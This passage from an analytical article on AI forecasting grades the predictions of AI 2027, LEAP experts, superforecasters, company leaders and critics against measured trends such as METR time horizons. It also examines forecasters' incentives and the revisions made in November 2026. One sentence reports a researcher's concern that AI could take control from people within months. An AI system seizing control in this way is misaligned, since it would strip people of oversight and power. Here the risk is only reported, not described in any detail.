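| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
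| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation | *AI 2027*: $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The grade for *AI 2027* depends on how the predictions are averaged and which curve progress is compared with. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% for 2025. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions. Still, they had committed to numbers in advance and released the spreadsheet, which most forecasters never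 do.

Todd also chose which forecasts to review. The largest underestimates were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and AI has improved fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how low scores grow. When progress on a benchmark is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can look stuck for years and then rise quickly.

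### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over to AGI

If experts were years too slow about FrontierMath, their AGI dates may be too late as well, but how far to bring them forward depends on why they are late. LEAP's experts expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028, but both groups put AGI almost 20 years after that. If the experts turn out to be three years too slow about the software tasks but right about how long AGI will take after that, their AGI date would move from 2050 to 2047.

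Nearly all the disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore about those 20 years. Its forecasters think that AI good enough at software will soon automate AI research and that the remaining abilities will follow quickly. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must think that automating AI research won't speed up progress much, or that long after AI does well on the benchmarks, it will still struggle to do hard-to-grade work, retain what it learns and gain knowledge of particular workplaces.

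Benchmark forecasts can't settle how far away AGI is, because an AI can do well on tests without being able to do the whole job. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was partly right about the technology, since within a few years AI could read some kinds of scan about as well as specialists. But it was wrong about the job, which also includes talking to other doctors, handling unusual cases and taking responsibility for the result. OpenAI's coding agents show a similar gap between test results and real work.

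A good record on benchmarks shows that a forecaster has understood the pace of AI research and not assumed that it must slow down. That gives some support to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, which depend on similar trends and extend only a year or two ahead. It gives much weaker support to a date for AI that can do nearly everything a good lawyer or manager does, because that has never happened and so nobody has a record of forecasting it.

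### What each group knows and what it stands to gain

Grace and colleagues caution that the AI researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. Most groups they checked responded at similar rates, so the survey probably didn't attract only enthusiasts. But researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those with one from North America, and differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain that gap.

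Superforecasters became known for predicting geopolitical events, where it often helps to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. They have little to gain from either answer about AGI, yet Todd judges that they did worse than AI experts. Knowing the field seems to have mattered more than general forecasting skill, at least over 18 months of unusually fast change.

Company leaders can see models that nobody outside has used, but they also benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe AGI is close. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. This adjustment is crude because the rule comes from much shorter forecasts about much smaller steps.

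The AI Futures Project has no AI model to sell, but it campaigns for a pause, and an early date makes the case more urgent. People who think AGI is near are also more likely to take up this kind of work. However, its forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human programmers, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Such a change may be sensible, but it shows how much a forecasting model's date can depend on one person's impression.

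Metaculus has the advantage of combining many people's forecasts and updating constantly. But its users choose to take part, and they probably find AI more interesting and expect AGI sooner than most people do. The long wait for an answer also weakens the incentive to be accurate, since a forecaster who predicts 2060 can't expect any credit for decades.

Prominent critics have reputations to protect too. Marcus has argued for much of his career that neural networks alone will not reach general intelligence, and he kept that view when AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics. He did at least make part of it testable at the end of 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from quickly learning an unfamiliar video game to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. AI has already come close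 on tasks like the video game, but it will be hard for anyone to judge whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.

### Who changed their mind in November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates had barely changed as of August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. Less than three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the project published a new forecast, and everyone who wrote it thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027.

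Others have also revised their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025, Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as people do. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, sees a risk that AI could take control from people within six to 12 months, and wants a pause.

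Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that anyone who had been listening to Anthropic and OpenAI should have shortened their timelines months earlier. Many sceptics, including Marcus, remain unconvinced.

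Several of the forecasters who changed their minds that month relied largely on METR's report, so these changes are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Lifland and colleagues name the report as their biggest single source. If its estimate is too high, their forecast and others based on the report are too early. The report also covers only one company. A second assessment, at another laboratory, would be more informative than ten more forecasts from people who had read the first.

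Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues state this condition for 2027, and Mowshowitz does for 2028. AI Impacts similarly asked respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that science would continue without major disruption. LEAP's question contains no such assumption, so the dates its forecasters gave should already allow for wars, regulation and agreements between companies.

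Assuming that nobody intervenes can make an unlikely event look likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The assumption also makes the forecast harder to score. The AI Futures Project is urging companies and governments to pause. If they did, and 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody would know whether the forecast had been right.
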